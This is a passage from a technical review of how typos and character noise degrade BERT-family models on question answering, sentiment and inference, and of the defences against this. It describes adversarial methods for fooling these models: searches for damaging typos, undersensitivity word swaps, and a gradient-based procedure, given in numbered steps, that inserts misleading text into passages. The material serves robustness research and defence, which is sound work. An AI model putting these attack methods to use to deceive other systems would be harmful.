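| 25% | 74.6 | 75.8 | 33.0 | 0.355 | 75.3 |

At every noise level, BERT lost about twice as many points on SQuAD as on SST-2, or slightly more. Guessing alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the noise makes a share d of the examples unreadable and the model guesses on those. SST-2 has two equally common labels, so half of the guesses are right and the score falls by about d/2. On SQuAD almost no guess is right, so the score falls by nearly d.

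Chance-corrected retention removes this difference by measuring how much of the score above guessing level survives the noise:

retention = (noisy score − chance score) / (clean score − chance score)

Taking 50 as the chance score for SST-2 and 0 for SQuAD, BERT's retention with 5% of characters replaced is 38.0/41.8 on SST-2 and 65.0/71.8 on SQuAD, or about 0.91 on both. With 25% replaced, it is 0.59 on SST-2 and 0.46 on SQuAD. Bagla and colleagues also tested RoBERTa and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same parameters in every layer. The same calculation gives:

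| Model | SST-2, 5% noise | SQuAD 2.0, 5% noise | SST-2, 25% noise | SQuAD 2.0, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT kept slightly more of their score on question answering than on sentiment at both noise levels. Only BERT did clearly worse on SQuAD, and only under heavy noise, with a quarter of the characters replaced. At that level, about three in four five-letter words contain an error, far more than people produce. The people who retyped the NoiseQA questions got 1.8% of the characters wrong. Near that rate, most of the gap between the two tasks seems to come from guessing.

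### Doubts about the calculation

The chance score of 50 for SST-2 suits accuracy, but Bagla and colleagues reported F1. Random guessing between two balanced labels gives an F1 of about 50, while always answering "favourable" gives 67 if F1 refers to that label. With a chance score of 60, BERT's retention at 25% noise would be 0.46 on both tasks. The gap between the tasks under heavy noise therefore depends on the chance score used for SST-2, and the paper does not establish which score is right.

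On SQuAD 2.0, a model that always abstains scores about 50 if half of the questions have no answer. Bagla and colleagues do not mention abstention, but they report 5,915 test pairs. The development set has 11,873 questions, of which 5,928 have an answer, so they may have scored only answerable ones. BERT's score of 33.0 at the highest noise level also suggests this, since always abstaining on a mixed set would have scored about 50. If so, the right chance score is 0. However, BERT may have learned from the unanswerable training questions to abstain when noise hides the answer, so the loss might be smaller on SQuAD 1.1, where it has to choose a span.

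Noise in the passage could also have damaged the answers. A five-letter word has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of staying intact when 5% of characters change and a 24% chance when 25% do. At those noise levels, BERT kept 91% and 46% of its F1, more than one would expect if the noise had altered the answers but not the references. Bagla and colleagues probably protected the answers, altered the references to match, or left the passages alone, but they do not specify which.

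A more serious problem is that the sequel's sentiment results disagree with those in *Noisy Text Data*, which used the same model and kind of noise and shares two authors with the sequel. In the earlier paper, BERT's F1 on SST-2 fell from 0.89 to 0.54 with 20% of the characters replaced, a retention of 0.10. In the sequel it fell to 0.79, a retention of 0.69. BERT's retention on SQuAD at that level was 0.58, so by the earlier figures, sentiment classification would be by far the more fragile task. The two papers agree better on STS-B, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.40.

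The sequel does not explain why its results differ from the earlier paper's. Its figures seem more plausible, because in the earlier paper BERT's F1 on IMDB dropped to 0.41 at the highest noise level. A classifier trained on noisy text should do at least as well as guessing, and this one did worse, so something may have gone wrong in training or scoring. The sequel also has the advantage of covering both tasks in one set of experiments. Still, the two versions of the same experiment differ by much more than the gap between tasks that they should help to measure.

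Which task loses more also depends on the measure. Náplava and colleagues report some of their results for grammatical analysis as a multiple of the model's errors on clean text. When BERT's scores in the first table are compared this way, sentiment classification looks worse. Noise in 5% of the characters multiplies BERT's distance from a perfect score by 1.5 on SST-2 and by 1.2 on SQuAD. The multiple is larger on SST-2 mainly because BERT made so few errors on clean film reviews.

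None of these corrections applies to adversarial typos, because a search for such typos can push a classifier well below chance. Jones and colleagues attacked BERT on six classification tasks from GLUE, and its average accuracy fell to 35.3% with a spelling corrector and to 12.2% when it had been trained on texts with added typos. Accuracy under a search can fall to 0 in both question answering and sentiment classification, so the raw losses can be compared directly. The gap that Sun and colleagues found therefore holds for adversarial typos, apart from the doubts about when their search stopped.

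### One typo per text

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList's typo test, a single swap of adjacent letters, on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets about airlines | BERT-base | 5.2% |
| Whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates | BERT-base | 18.2% |
| SQuAD | BERT-large | 11.6% |

SQuAD falls between sentiment classification and the Quora task, which is the most fragile even though it has only two possible outputs. RoBERTa also lost less on sentiment classification (3.8%) than on SQuAD (12.0%). The Quora task requires comparing two texts, as does STS-B, the task on which BERT's score fell fastest in Bagla and colleagues' experiment. Extractive question answering also involves two texts, because the model has to relate the question to the passage. Sentiment classification only requires detecting approval or disapproval in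 one text. Comparing two texts may be what makes a task fragile, whatever form the answer takes.

The sentiment rate may be too low for a fair comparison. The tweets are full of account names, and a typo that turns "@JetBlue" into "@JeBtlue" is irrelevant to whether the passenger was satisfied. The rate also varies between systems. Three commercial sentiment services changed their predictions for 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of the tweets, and the last two are close to BERT-large's rate on SQuAD. BERT-large might also have done better than BERT-base on the first two tasks.

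Natural language inference also requires comparing two texts. A model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Aspillaga and colleagues misspelt one word of each hypothesis in MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs, by swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5% for BERT-large, from 90.0% to 85.3% for RoBERTa and from 89.2% to 83.5% for XLNet. They consider these losses small and attribute this to the attention mechanism recovering the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but they note that only one word had changed.

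Guessing among three labels is right about a third of the time. Of the 52.7 points BERT scored above that level on inference, it kept 46.2, or 88%. This is close to the roughly 90% of exact matches it kept on the retyped NoiseQA questions that contained an error. A single typo does about as much damage to inference as to extractive question answering, even though inference looks more robust in raw points. But neither task seems as fragile as spotting duplicate questions, so comparing two texts cannot be the whole explanation.

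Moradi and Samwald (2021) found the opposite order in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They trained BERT-large on clean text and tested it on texts with one random error each, using seven kinds of character-level change, including wrong capitals. The average loss was 17.4 points on sentiment, 12.2 on question answering and 9.8 on sentence similarity. Their question answering dataset, WikiQA, has models choose whole sentences as answers, so the result does not show how well BERT finds the ends of a span. But the model still has to compare a question with other text, so by the reasoning above it should have lost more than the sentiment classifier.

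The sentiment figure may be unreliable. A random swap lowered BERT's score by 13.9 points, whereas Sun and colleagues' program, which could try several typos in a random word and keep the most damaging one, lowered it by only 6.8 points on sentences from the same collection of reviews. Moradi and Samwald also found that allowing up to four errors instead of one lowered BERT's score by only another 3.9 points. A second random typo should do nearly as much damage as the first, so something else about the altered texts may have lowered the scores.

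The number of labels is also unclear. Moradi and Samwald describe five, from "very negative" to "very positive", but BERT's clean accuracy of 92.2% would be extraordinarily high with five labels. BERT's retention on sentiment is 0.59 if there are two labels, which makes the chance score 50, and 0.76 if there are five, which makes it about 20.

### Thousands of possible answers

A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, and a reader chooses among thousands of spans. If a passage has n tokens and an answer may have at most L, the number of possible spans is

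nL − L(L − 1)/2

With a passage of 150 tokens and a limit of 30 tokens per answer, the model chooses among 4,065 possible spans. A typo in the question can change the score of every span, and the model answers incorrectly if any of the other 4,064 scores higher than the correct one. In binary sentiment classification, only one other label can score higher than the correct one.

Most of these competing answers hardly matter, because BERT scores them far below the best one. In the invented example about when the library opened, only the two years are serious candidates, so the choice is almost as narrow as one between two labels. A typo also changed BERT's prediction more often on the Quora duplicate-question task, which has only two labels, than on SQuAD. The opposite would be expected if the number of possible outputs were decisive.

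BERT's results on finding names in news text are further evidence against this explanation. The task requires a label for every word in a sentence, which allows an enormous number of combinations, yet with 25% of characters replaced, BERT kept 80% of its clean F1, its highest retention on any of the five tasks. The comparison is imperfect because each name is scored separately, so a mistake on one does not affect the others. But it suggests that having many possible outputs lowers a model's score mainly by making lucky guesses rare, which the retention formula already accounts for.

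### Strict scoring

Typos can make a sentiment classifier much less confident without lowering its accuracy, as long as it still predicts the correct label. In question answering, a model that adds one word to the correct answer gets no credit under exact match. If this strictness explained most of the loss on question answering, F1 should fall much less than exact match, because it gives partial credit for overlapping words.

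BERT's scores followed this pattern under Sun and colleagues' search, but not with the random typos in NoiseQA. Ravichander and colleagues also tested RoBERTa and two versions of BiDAF, an older recurrent network, one of them with word vectors from ELMo:

| Reader | Loss in exact match | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa | 7.3 | 7.5 |

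Partial credit made almost no difference for any of them. Strict scoring can explain part of the loss when a search picks the typos, but little of the loss from ordinary typos. It also cannot explain the results of Bagla and colleagues, who scored SQuAD only by F1, which gives partial credit.

### How much a question can lose

A film review often gives its verdict more than once, so if a typo damages "charming", the reader can still rely on "affecting". Questions are shorter and seldom repeat information. An SST-2 sentence averages about 19 words, so one typo damages only about a twentieth of it, compared with nearly a tenth of an average SQuAD question. Experiments with one typo per text, such as those of Sun and colleagues, therefore put question answering at a disadvantage. Bagla and colleagues scaled the number of errors to the length of the text, which may be one reason the two tasks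 fared equally in their experiment at 5% noise.

The two sentiment datasets allow a rough test of whether longer text helps, since the task is the same but the texts in IMDB are much longer. With 5% of characters replaced, BERT's retention was 0.95 on IMDB and 0.91 on SST-2, so the extra text helped a little. At 25%, it was 0.59 on both. BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, and noise splits words into more pieces, so less of a long review fits when noise is heavy. This may have cancelled out the advantage of length.

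The test gives no direct evidence about questions, which are shorter than either kind of review and serve a different purpose. For a human reader, a single word can determine what a question is about. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, discuss a SQuAD passage that says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. If the word "Broncos" were removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", a reader couldn't tell which team it was about. Whether a typo in that word harms a model depends on whether the model uses the word.

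### Words that question and passage share

A model that finds answers largely by matching words is likely to be sensitive to spelling. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) measured how well BERT could answer questions by matching words alone. They replaced every word in SQuAD 1.1 with a tag that gave only its part of speech and a number, such as "@noun7". A word that occurred in both the question and the passage got the same tag in both places, even if its ending differed.

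The question "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" became a string of tags, and BERT still picked out the three tags that stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". BERT-large, trained on such text with a vocabulary of only 248 tokens, reached an F1 of 61.2, about two thirds of its score on normal text.

Matching works less well when there is more text to search. On HotpotQA, the same method gave an F1 of 56.4 with only the relevant paragraphs and 16.8 when the input also contained irrelevant ones. In SQuAD's single short passages, shared words are often enough to find the answer. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested BERT readers on five datasets and similarly concluded that they can do well with heuristics based on named entities and the overlap between question and passage, without learning to comprehend the text.

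This explanation accounts for more of the results than the others. A match requires two intact copies of a word. If 5% of the characters in both texts change, a five-letter word has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of staying intact in both, compared with 77% for a single copy. With 25% noise, the figures are 6% and 24%. A task that depends on matches should therefore lose more than a task that needs only one text, as STS-B did in Bagla and colleagues' experiment, where its correlation at 25% noise was 40% of the clean value. In the CheckList test, the typo was in only one of the two texts, but that is enough to break a match.

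The results for STS-B may have other causes, however. Its training set has only 5,749 sentence pairs, compared with 67,349 examples in SST-2, so BERT had less opportunity to adapt to the noise. STS-B is also scored by correlation rather than by the percentage of correct answers, so keeping 40% of that score is not the same as keeping 40% of an F1 score. The experiment by Sugawara and colleagues shows that matches are often sufficient for BERT, but it does not prove that BERT relies on them when it can read the actual words.

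A better test would put equally severe typos into question words that occur in the passage and into question words that do not, and compare the losses. The closest result is from retrieval, where Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that typos in phrases shared with the passage did more harm than typos in random words. A similar result for reading comprehension models would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between question answering and sentiment classification, which differ in many other ways.

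### Readers that ignore the question

A model that answers questions by matching their words often still succeeds when those words are removed. Ravichander and colleagues deleted all the nouns and adjectives from the XQuAD questions, and BERT's F1 fell from 84.7 to 66.0. Deleting all the conjunctions, pronouns and articles instead lowered it to 67.8. In another test, they replaced one name in each question with a placeholder, and BERT's performance dropped by only 3.2%. Removing only the final question mark, which a person would hardly miss, lowered its score by 5.1 points.

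The deletions also help to interpret the damage from typos in the same groups of words:

| Words affected | F1 lost to typos | F1 lost to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns and adjectives | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| All conjunctions, pronouns and articles | 6.7 | 16.9 |

On average, BERT therefore does better with a misspelt word than with no word at all, although the pieces of the misspelt word may mislead it in individual cases. Including the misspelt word recovered a little over a third of the loss from missing nouns and adjectives, and about 60% of the loss from missing words in the other group.

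Feng and colleagues removed as many words as possible from SQuAD questions without changing the answers given by DrQA, an older system than BERT. Their program repeatedly deleted words that seemed unimportant to the prediction and kept only deletions that left the predicted span exactly the same. On average, DrQA needed only 2.3 words of each question to give the same answer. When the program reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", DrQA's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered the shortened questions, their F1 fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

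Shortened questions are unnatural, so it isn't obvious what a good model should do with them. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, instead searched for complete questions that mean something different but get the same answer. They attacked a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which had learned to abstain when a passage contains no answer. In one passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Replacing "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question raised the probability of that answer to 99%.

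An attack counted as successful only if BERT gave the same answer with a higher probability than before. The program succeeded on up to 95% of the questions BERT had tried to answer when it replaced words with others of the same part of speech, and on more than half when it exchanged names. Some of the new questions were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the same correct answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample and judged 51% of the successful word replacements and 84% of the successful name replacements to be valid. Together, these figures suggest that valid attacks exist for roughly half of the questions with either method.

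A one-letter typo can change BERT's answer, even though BERT can give the same answer to a completely different question. Both weaknesses could arise if BERT uses only a few of the words in a question. Take the passage "The museum opened in 1911 and has four floors" and the question "When did the museum open?" A model that only looks for a date after seeing "when" will still answer "1911" if the question is about a library, but may fail if the user types "Whrn". A model that used all the words would be more likely to abstain when asked about the library, and could infer from "did the museum open" that the misspelt word was probably "when".

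The searches also exaggerate the contrast. Feng and colleagues searched for words they could delete without changing DrQA's answer, and Welbl and colleagues searched for replacements that left BERT's answer unchanged. Sun and colleagues searched for typos that changed BERT's answer. All three searches could choose from many options for each question, and each found cases of the behaviour it was designed to find. The random typos and the deletions in NoiseQA were not selected for their effect on a model, and they show a more moderate sensitivity in both directions.

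The words a model relies on also may not be the ones that matter to a person, and they can change as the question changes. In the football example, DrQA's gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least after the program removed one other word. A word that ranks low in the original question may therefore still matter once another word is missing or misspelt.

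## Training on typos and correcting them

Developers can protect BERT against typos without changing its architecture, either by fine-tuning it on text that contains typos or by correcting the input first. Fine-tuning only helps if the typos in later input resemble those in the training text, while correction can change words that were already right.

### Adding misspelt questions to the training set

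Ravichander and colleagues took the roughly 90,000 training questions of SQuAD 1.1 and had their keyboard program make a misspelt copy of each. The passages stayed the same, so the positions of the correct answers did too. They then fine-tuned BERT on the clean and misspelt questions together. For comparison, they made noisy copies in two other ways. In one, a program read the questions aloud and another transcribed them. In the other, a program translated them into German and back. The table gives F1 on the XQuAD questions:

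| Noise added in training | Clean | Retyped by people | Corrupted by the keyboard program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 81.8 | 74.4 |
| Keyboard | 83.9 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Speech | 83.4 | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| Translation | 83.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 |
| All three | 80.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |

The 74.4 comes from the paper's appendix, while its main results give 73.6 for the same test. The paper's summary table also pairs the keyboard-trained model's clean score (83.9) with the speech-trained model's score on retyped questions (82.4), though neither model achieved both.

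Training BERT on keyboard typos recovered 43% of the F1 it had lost to program-generated typos, but only 13% of the F1 it had lost to typos made by people. The program-generated typos were the easier test because the same program had produced the training typos, while people's typos were fewer and more varied.

The 0.4-point gain on the retyped questions amounts to fewer than five correct answers out of 1,190, and the loss on clean questions was twice as large. Whether keyboard training is worthwhile therefore depends on how many questions contain errors. About half of the retyped questions do. If the effect is proportional to the share of questions with errors, the gains and losses cancel out when that share is about 35% for F1 or about 14% for exact match. These thresholds are very rough because the differences are so small.

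Training on speech noise helped BERT with people's typos slightly more than training on keyboard noise did, but the difference was only two or three answers. One possible reason is that the transcription program often misspells words. It transcribed a recording of "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" as "how many pantols the tent places were slected for the probol". BERT also learned from speech noise to handle questions without punctuation. When Ravichander and colleagues removed all punctuation from the questions, the speech-trained model scored an F1 of 82.7, while ordinary BERT scored 79.2. This ability would have helped if some typists left out the question mark.

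### Training on look-alike letters

Training seems far more effective against the look-alike characters that Winston Wu and colleagues put into SQuAD passages. Those characters raised BERT-large's errors from 1,732 to 4,028. Retraining with look-alikes in half of the examples reduced the errors to 1,931, and retraining with look-alikes in all of them reduced the errors to 1,856. In both cases, retraining removed more than 90% of the additional errors.

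Look-alike characters are easier to learn than typos because each letter has only a few look-alikes, so a model can learn which letter each one stands for. Typos can turn a single word into hundreds of different strings. The experiment also left the answers unaltered, so a retrained model could have learned to find them by looking for a stretch of normal letters.

Other results from the study suggest that this happened. The reader built on ELMo made 3,732 errors on clean passages after ordinary training, but only 3,115 on altered passages after training with half of the examples altered. In the same comparison on TriviaQA, BERT's errors fell from 6,089 to 5,908. Noise should not make questions easier unless it helps give away the answer. Replacing words with other real words leaves no such clue, and retraining hardly helped there, reducing BERT's errors on SQuAD only from 2,981 to 2,858.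 Winston Wu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the models' ability to handle unseen words. They tested the retrained models only on altered passages, so it is unknown whether retraining made the models worse on clean text.

### Errors that the training did not include

Training on one kind of noise can make BERT worse at handling another. In NoiseQA, training on keyboard noise lowered F1 from 67.1 to 66.0 on questions that people had read aloud, while training on speech noise raised it to 75.9. Training on all three of the paper's kinds of noise together lowered F1 on retyped questions by 3.3 points compared with BERT trained without noise.

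Sperduti and Moreo describe a similar result from Heigold and colleagues (2018), who trained separate translation and grammatical tagging models on clean text, scrambled words, swapped letters and replaced letters. All the models did noticeably worse on kinds of noise they had not been trained on. Sperduti and Moreo consider it nearly impossible for a training set to cover every misspelling. A developer who knows who the users are could at least imitate their errors, as Náplava and colleagues' program does for several groups of writers.

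Training on random typos gives little protection against typos chosen to fool the model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned their sentiment classifier on additional reviews with one random typo each, and its accuracy under a search for the worst single typo fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. Repeatedly adding typos that fooled the current model raised accuracy only to 47.0%. The retrained models did well on their training examples but failed on typos in new words. One would expect this from WordPiece, since learning what "ins", "##pi", "##rd" stands for doesn't teach a model what the fragments of another word stand for.

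Jones and colleagues found the same on QNLI, a task based on SQuAD in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Adding four misspelt copies of each training example raised BERT's accuracy from 0.7% to 10.7% under a search that could misspell every word, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Adversarial training with inserted text

Adversarial training usually means training a model on examples that were designed to fool it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, use the reader's gradients to construct such examples:

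1. Keep the reader's parameters fixed and insert ten artificial vectors between two sentences of a passage. Each is a weighted average of real word vectors, eᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with positive weights that add up to 1.
2. Use gradients to adjust the weights until the reader tends to choose an answer inside the inserted stretch and gives the correct answer a low probability.
3. Replace each artificial vector with the word that has the largest weight. The result is a ten-word text, usually nonsense.
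4. Add the altered passages to the training set, retrain the reader and start again, for up to five rounds.

They tested the method on five sets of adversarial passages. Average F1 rose from 59.0 to 73.0 for BERT-base, from 69.2 to 78.3 for BERT-large and from 75.5 to 83.9 for ERNIE 2.0, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu. QANet, a simpler and older model, improved only from 64.9 to 68.0. On ordinary SQuAD questions, BERT-base lost 0.5 points and ERNIE 2.0 lost none.

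All five test sets add misleading text to the passage without changing the original words, and none was designed to test typos. One example happens to have a misspelling in its question, "What distinct quality of combustion was absent from philogiston theory?" The passage has the correct "phlogiston", and BERT-base still correctly answers "Air". It switches to "engine" only when the passage also contains a sentence about the combustion of an engine.

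The method may therefore not make BERT any more robust to typos. The texts it generates contain stray word pieces such as "##m", which look a little like fragments of a misspelt word. But the words that connect the question to the passage stay intact, so the model isn't trained to recover them when they are misspelt.

### Spellcheckers and word recognisers

Correction needs no retraining of BERT. A classic spellchecker chooses the word w with the highest value of

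P(w) × P(typed string | w)

where the first factor is the probability of the word in its context, and the second is the probability that someone who meant w would type this string. In NoiseQA, a spellchecker raised BERT's F1 on the retyped questions by 1.41 points. That is half of the loss from typos and more than any of the noisy training sets achieved. The retyped questions suit a spellchecker, however, because they contain few misspellings of unfamiliar names.

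A spellchecker can also change correctly spelled words. Sperduti and Moreo point out that some words, such as "labour" and "labor", have no single standard spelling. If the passage and the question both contain "labour" and a spellchecker changes only the question to "labor", it removes a match that BERT could have used.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network, called a word recogniser, to restore misspelt words:

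1. Describe each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, ignoring their order.
2. Feed these descriptions into a small recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, so that it can use the neighbouring words.
3. For each position, predict the intended word from a list of 10,000, or predict "unknown".
4. If the prediction is "unknown", either keep the word as typed, replace it with the neutral word "a", or use the prediction of a second recogniser, which has a list of about 78,000 words.
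5. Pass the resulting sentence to BERT.

The network was trained on film reviews full of artificial typos, with the original words as the correct output. Step 1 ignores the order of the inner letters, so "insipre" and "inspire" have the same description, and swapping inner letters has no effect.

The table compares the three options in step 4 with the spellchecker After the Deadline. The word errors come from a test with a typo in nearly every longer word. The other columns give BERT's accuracy on film reviews, in per cent, when a search chooses the typos:

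| Correction | Word errors left | No typo | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, keep the word | 10.2% | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral word protected BERT best, although it left more words wrong than the second recogniser did. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to lower sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs that the typos in a word produce, divided by the number of typos. When sensitivity is lower, a search over typos can produce fewer different inputs and has fewer chances to find one that fools BERT. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser kept unknown words, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

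This advantage matters less for ordinary typos, and the neutral word is a poor choice for question answering because it also erases correctly spelt names that are not on the list. Pruthi and colleagues did not test question answering, but they saw this problem when BERT judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. With the neutral word, accuracy on 200 clean pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0%. Keeping unknown words did not lower accuracy on clean text, and accuracy under a search for one typo was 84.5%, compared with 60.0% without correction. On QNLI, where Jones and colleagues used the recogniser with the neutral word, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.5% on clean text but rose from 0.7% to 32.3% under their stronger search.

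Both groups allowed typos only between a word's first and last letters, which favours a recogniser that relies on those two letters. A typo that changes the last letter, such as "inspird" for "inspire", would have been a harder test.

Jones and colleagues reduced the number of possible inputs even further. Their method, RobEn, sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups, often putting together words that share a possible typo, and replaces every word with the most common member of its group. It treats a typo like the most common word that could have produced it. This leaves so few versions of a sentence that a program can usually check them all. On QNLI, BERT classified 71.9% of the examples correctly under every permitted combination of typos, but its accuracy on clean text was only 76.6%. In question answering, RobEn would do the most harm to rare names, since it blanks out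 any word that is neither on the list nor a typo of a listed word.

### Repairing the question from the passage

Ravichander and colleagues repaired questions using the passage, which often contains the correct spelling of a misspelt question word. For each question word that does not occur in the passage, their program finds the passage word with the lowest character error rate, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace divided by the length of the word. If the rate is below 0.5, the program substitutes the passage word. One version repairs only nouns and adjectives, and another only names.

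In the earlier example about the museum and the library, the user's "libraty" is not in the passage. The nearest passage word is "library", which differs in one letter out of seven, a rate of 0.14. The program substitutes it, and BERT can again match the question to the sentence about the library.

The same rule can damage a correct question. Suppose the passage is "The painter moved to Oslo in 1911. Her pupil Marta followed in 1923." The painter's name, Marja, appears only earlier in the article. If someone asks "When did Marja move to Oslo?", the program finds "Marta" at a rate of 0.2 and substitutes it for "Marja". BERT will then probably answer 1923 instead of 1911. Ordinary words are also at risk because the threshold is high. For example, "river" could become "rival", at a rate of 0.4.

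Such mistakes seem to be rare or to do little harm on SQuAD, because F1 on clean questions stayed at about 84.8 with both versions. On the retyped questions, F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.6 when the program repaired nouns and adjectives and to 82.2 when it repaired names. The method did about as well as noisy training and avoided its loss on clean text, but it did less well than the spellchecker. The method cannot correct "Whrn", for example, if "when" is not in the passage. On the keyboard program's typos, repairing nouns and adjectives did not help, and repairing names raised F1 by 0.9 points.

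Repair also requires the right passage, so a search engine cannot use it before finding that passage. Ravichander and colleagues suggest it for questions about a known document, such as a manual.

### Correction by language models

Large language models can correct a question using far more knowledge of words and names than a spellchecker has, but they may also rewrite parts that were right. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, tested this with systems that retrieve Wikipedia passages and have a language model write the answer. They put spelling, keyboard and look-alike errors into some of the questions of six datasets. Averaging their results for Llama 3 8B over the datasets gives these F1 scores:

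| Method | No questions with errors | 20% with errors | 40% with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.3 | 35.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 told to correct the question | 28.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Retriever trained on errors | 39.7 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| The same retriever and a fine-tuned corrector | 39.7 | 37.7 | 35.3 |

Telling Llama 3 to correct the question did more harm than the errors did, even when 40% of the questions contained errors. Kepu Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, caused by language models' tendency to produce common and fluent phrases. But correction lowered the score on clean questions by over ten points, a loss so large that Llama 3 may often have done something else, such as answering the question instead of correcting it. The results for the other model, Qwen2 7B, are hard to believe, since its F1 with direct correction was higher when 40% of the questions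 had errors than when none did.

The fine-tuned corrector worked much better. It was trained on 1,000 examples to take a misspelt question and retrieved passages and return only the corrected question. NoiseQA also used the passage to repair questions, but with a fixed threshold instead of a trained model. When 40% of the questions had errors, the corrector added 1.6 points to the gain from the better retriever. When none had errors, it didn't lower the score.

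Correction can also fail because the corrector does not account for a language's typical errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested typos in the letters that make up Korean syllables. When the typos replaced one letter with another, correcting the input with a general correction model lowered the scores of all four language models tested. A warning that the question might contain typos was not a reliable substitute for correction, and it made Qwen3-4B perform worse on every type of typo.

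Search engines also need correction to be fast. *Sandwich Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put one error into each of nearly 280,000 real Chinese search queries by replacing a character, leaving out a word or swapping two words. GPT-4o restored 26% of the shopping queries, 31% of the video queries and 38% of the medical ones. These figures are low partly because a short query with a missing word often has several plausible corrections. A much smaller model that Chen Zhang and colleagues trained for the task restored 21%, 31% and 38%. It took about half a second to correct a short query, but some search engines allow only milliseconds.

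Such a delay is acceptable in a system whose users already wait for a language model to write the answer. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists at the ATLAS experiment that uses a small language model to correct the spelling of each question before searching for documents. The assistant can also rewrite questions more freely, but this option is off by default.

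## Encoders that read characters

Noisy training and spelling correction leave BERT's tokenizer unchanged, so any typo that gets past them still breaks a word into odd pieces. Several research groups have instead changed the model's input. Most give the model the letters of each word, either alongside the pieces or in place of them, but one method hides small spelling differences from the model.

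### Two channels in CharBERT

Ma and colleagues designed CharBERT to keep BERT's pieces and add a second channel for characters. Their example is "backhand", which WordPiece splits into "back" and "hand". Without the "k", the pieces become "b", "ach" and "and", so both original pieces are lost although seven of the eight letters remain. The character channel uses those letters:

1. Look up a learned vector for each character of the input.
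2. Run a small recurrent network over all the characters, forwards and backwards.
3. For each piece, join the network's outputs at the first and last character into one vector.

The network processes characters across piece boundaries, so the vector for "ach" also contains information about the "b" before it and the "and" after it.

The two channels then pass through the same transformer layers. After each layer, a further module mixes them and adds the result to both:

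t′ᵢ = tᵢ + aᵢ and h′ᵢ = hᵢ + bᵢ

Here tᵢ is the vector of piece i in the ordinary channel, hᵢ is its vector in the character channel, and aᵢ and bᵢ are two different transformations of the mixture. The module adds to the old vectors instead of replacing them, so each channel keeps its own information. For SQuAD, the last step joins the outputs of both channels and scores every position as a possible start or end of the answer. The added components have about 5 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

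Ma and colleagues started from BERT's trained parameters and continued training on the English Wikipedia. The ordinary channel still predicted hidden tokens. For the character channel, a program dropped, added or swapped inner letters in 15% of the words, and the model was trained to predict the original word from a list of 30,000. Predicting whole words avoids the problem that a misspelt word and its correct form often split into different numbers of tokens.

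### The test on SQuAD 2.0

For the test, a program misspelt only words of at least four letters in the questions. It gave each one a random deletion, insertion, swap or keyboard slip. Ma and colleagues call this an attack, but there was no search for harmful typos. They compared CharBERT with ordinary BERT, with a BERT that had continued training on the same noisy text but had no character channel, and with BERT behind the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. The table gives F1:

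| Model | Clean questions | Misspelt questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.3 | 50.1 | 26.2 |
| BERT trained on typos | 76.6 | 52.4 | 24.2 |
| BERT with word recogniser | 63.5 | 55.2 | 8.3 |
| CharBERT | 78.6 | 56.3 | 22.3 |

(Another table in the paper gives the typo-trained BERT a clean score of 77.4.)

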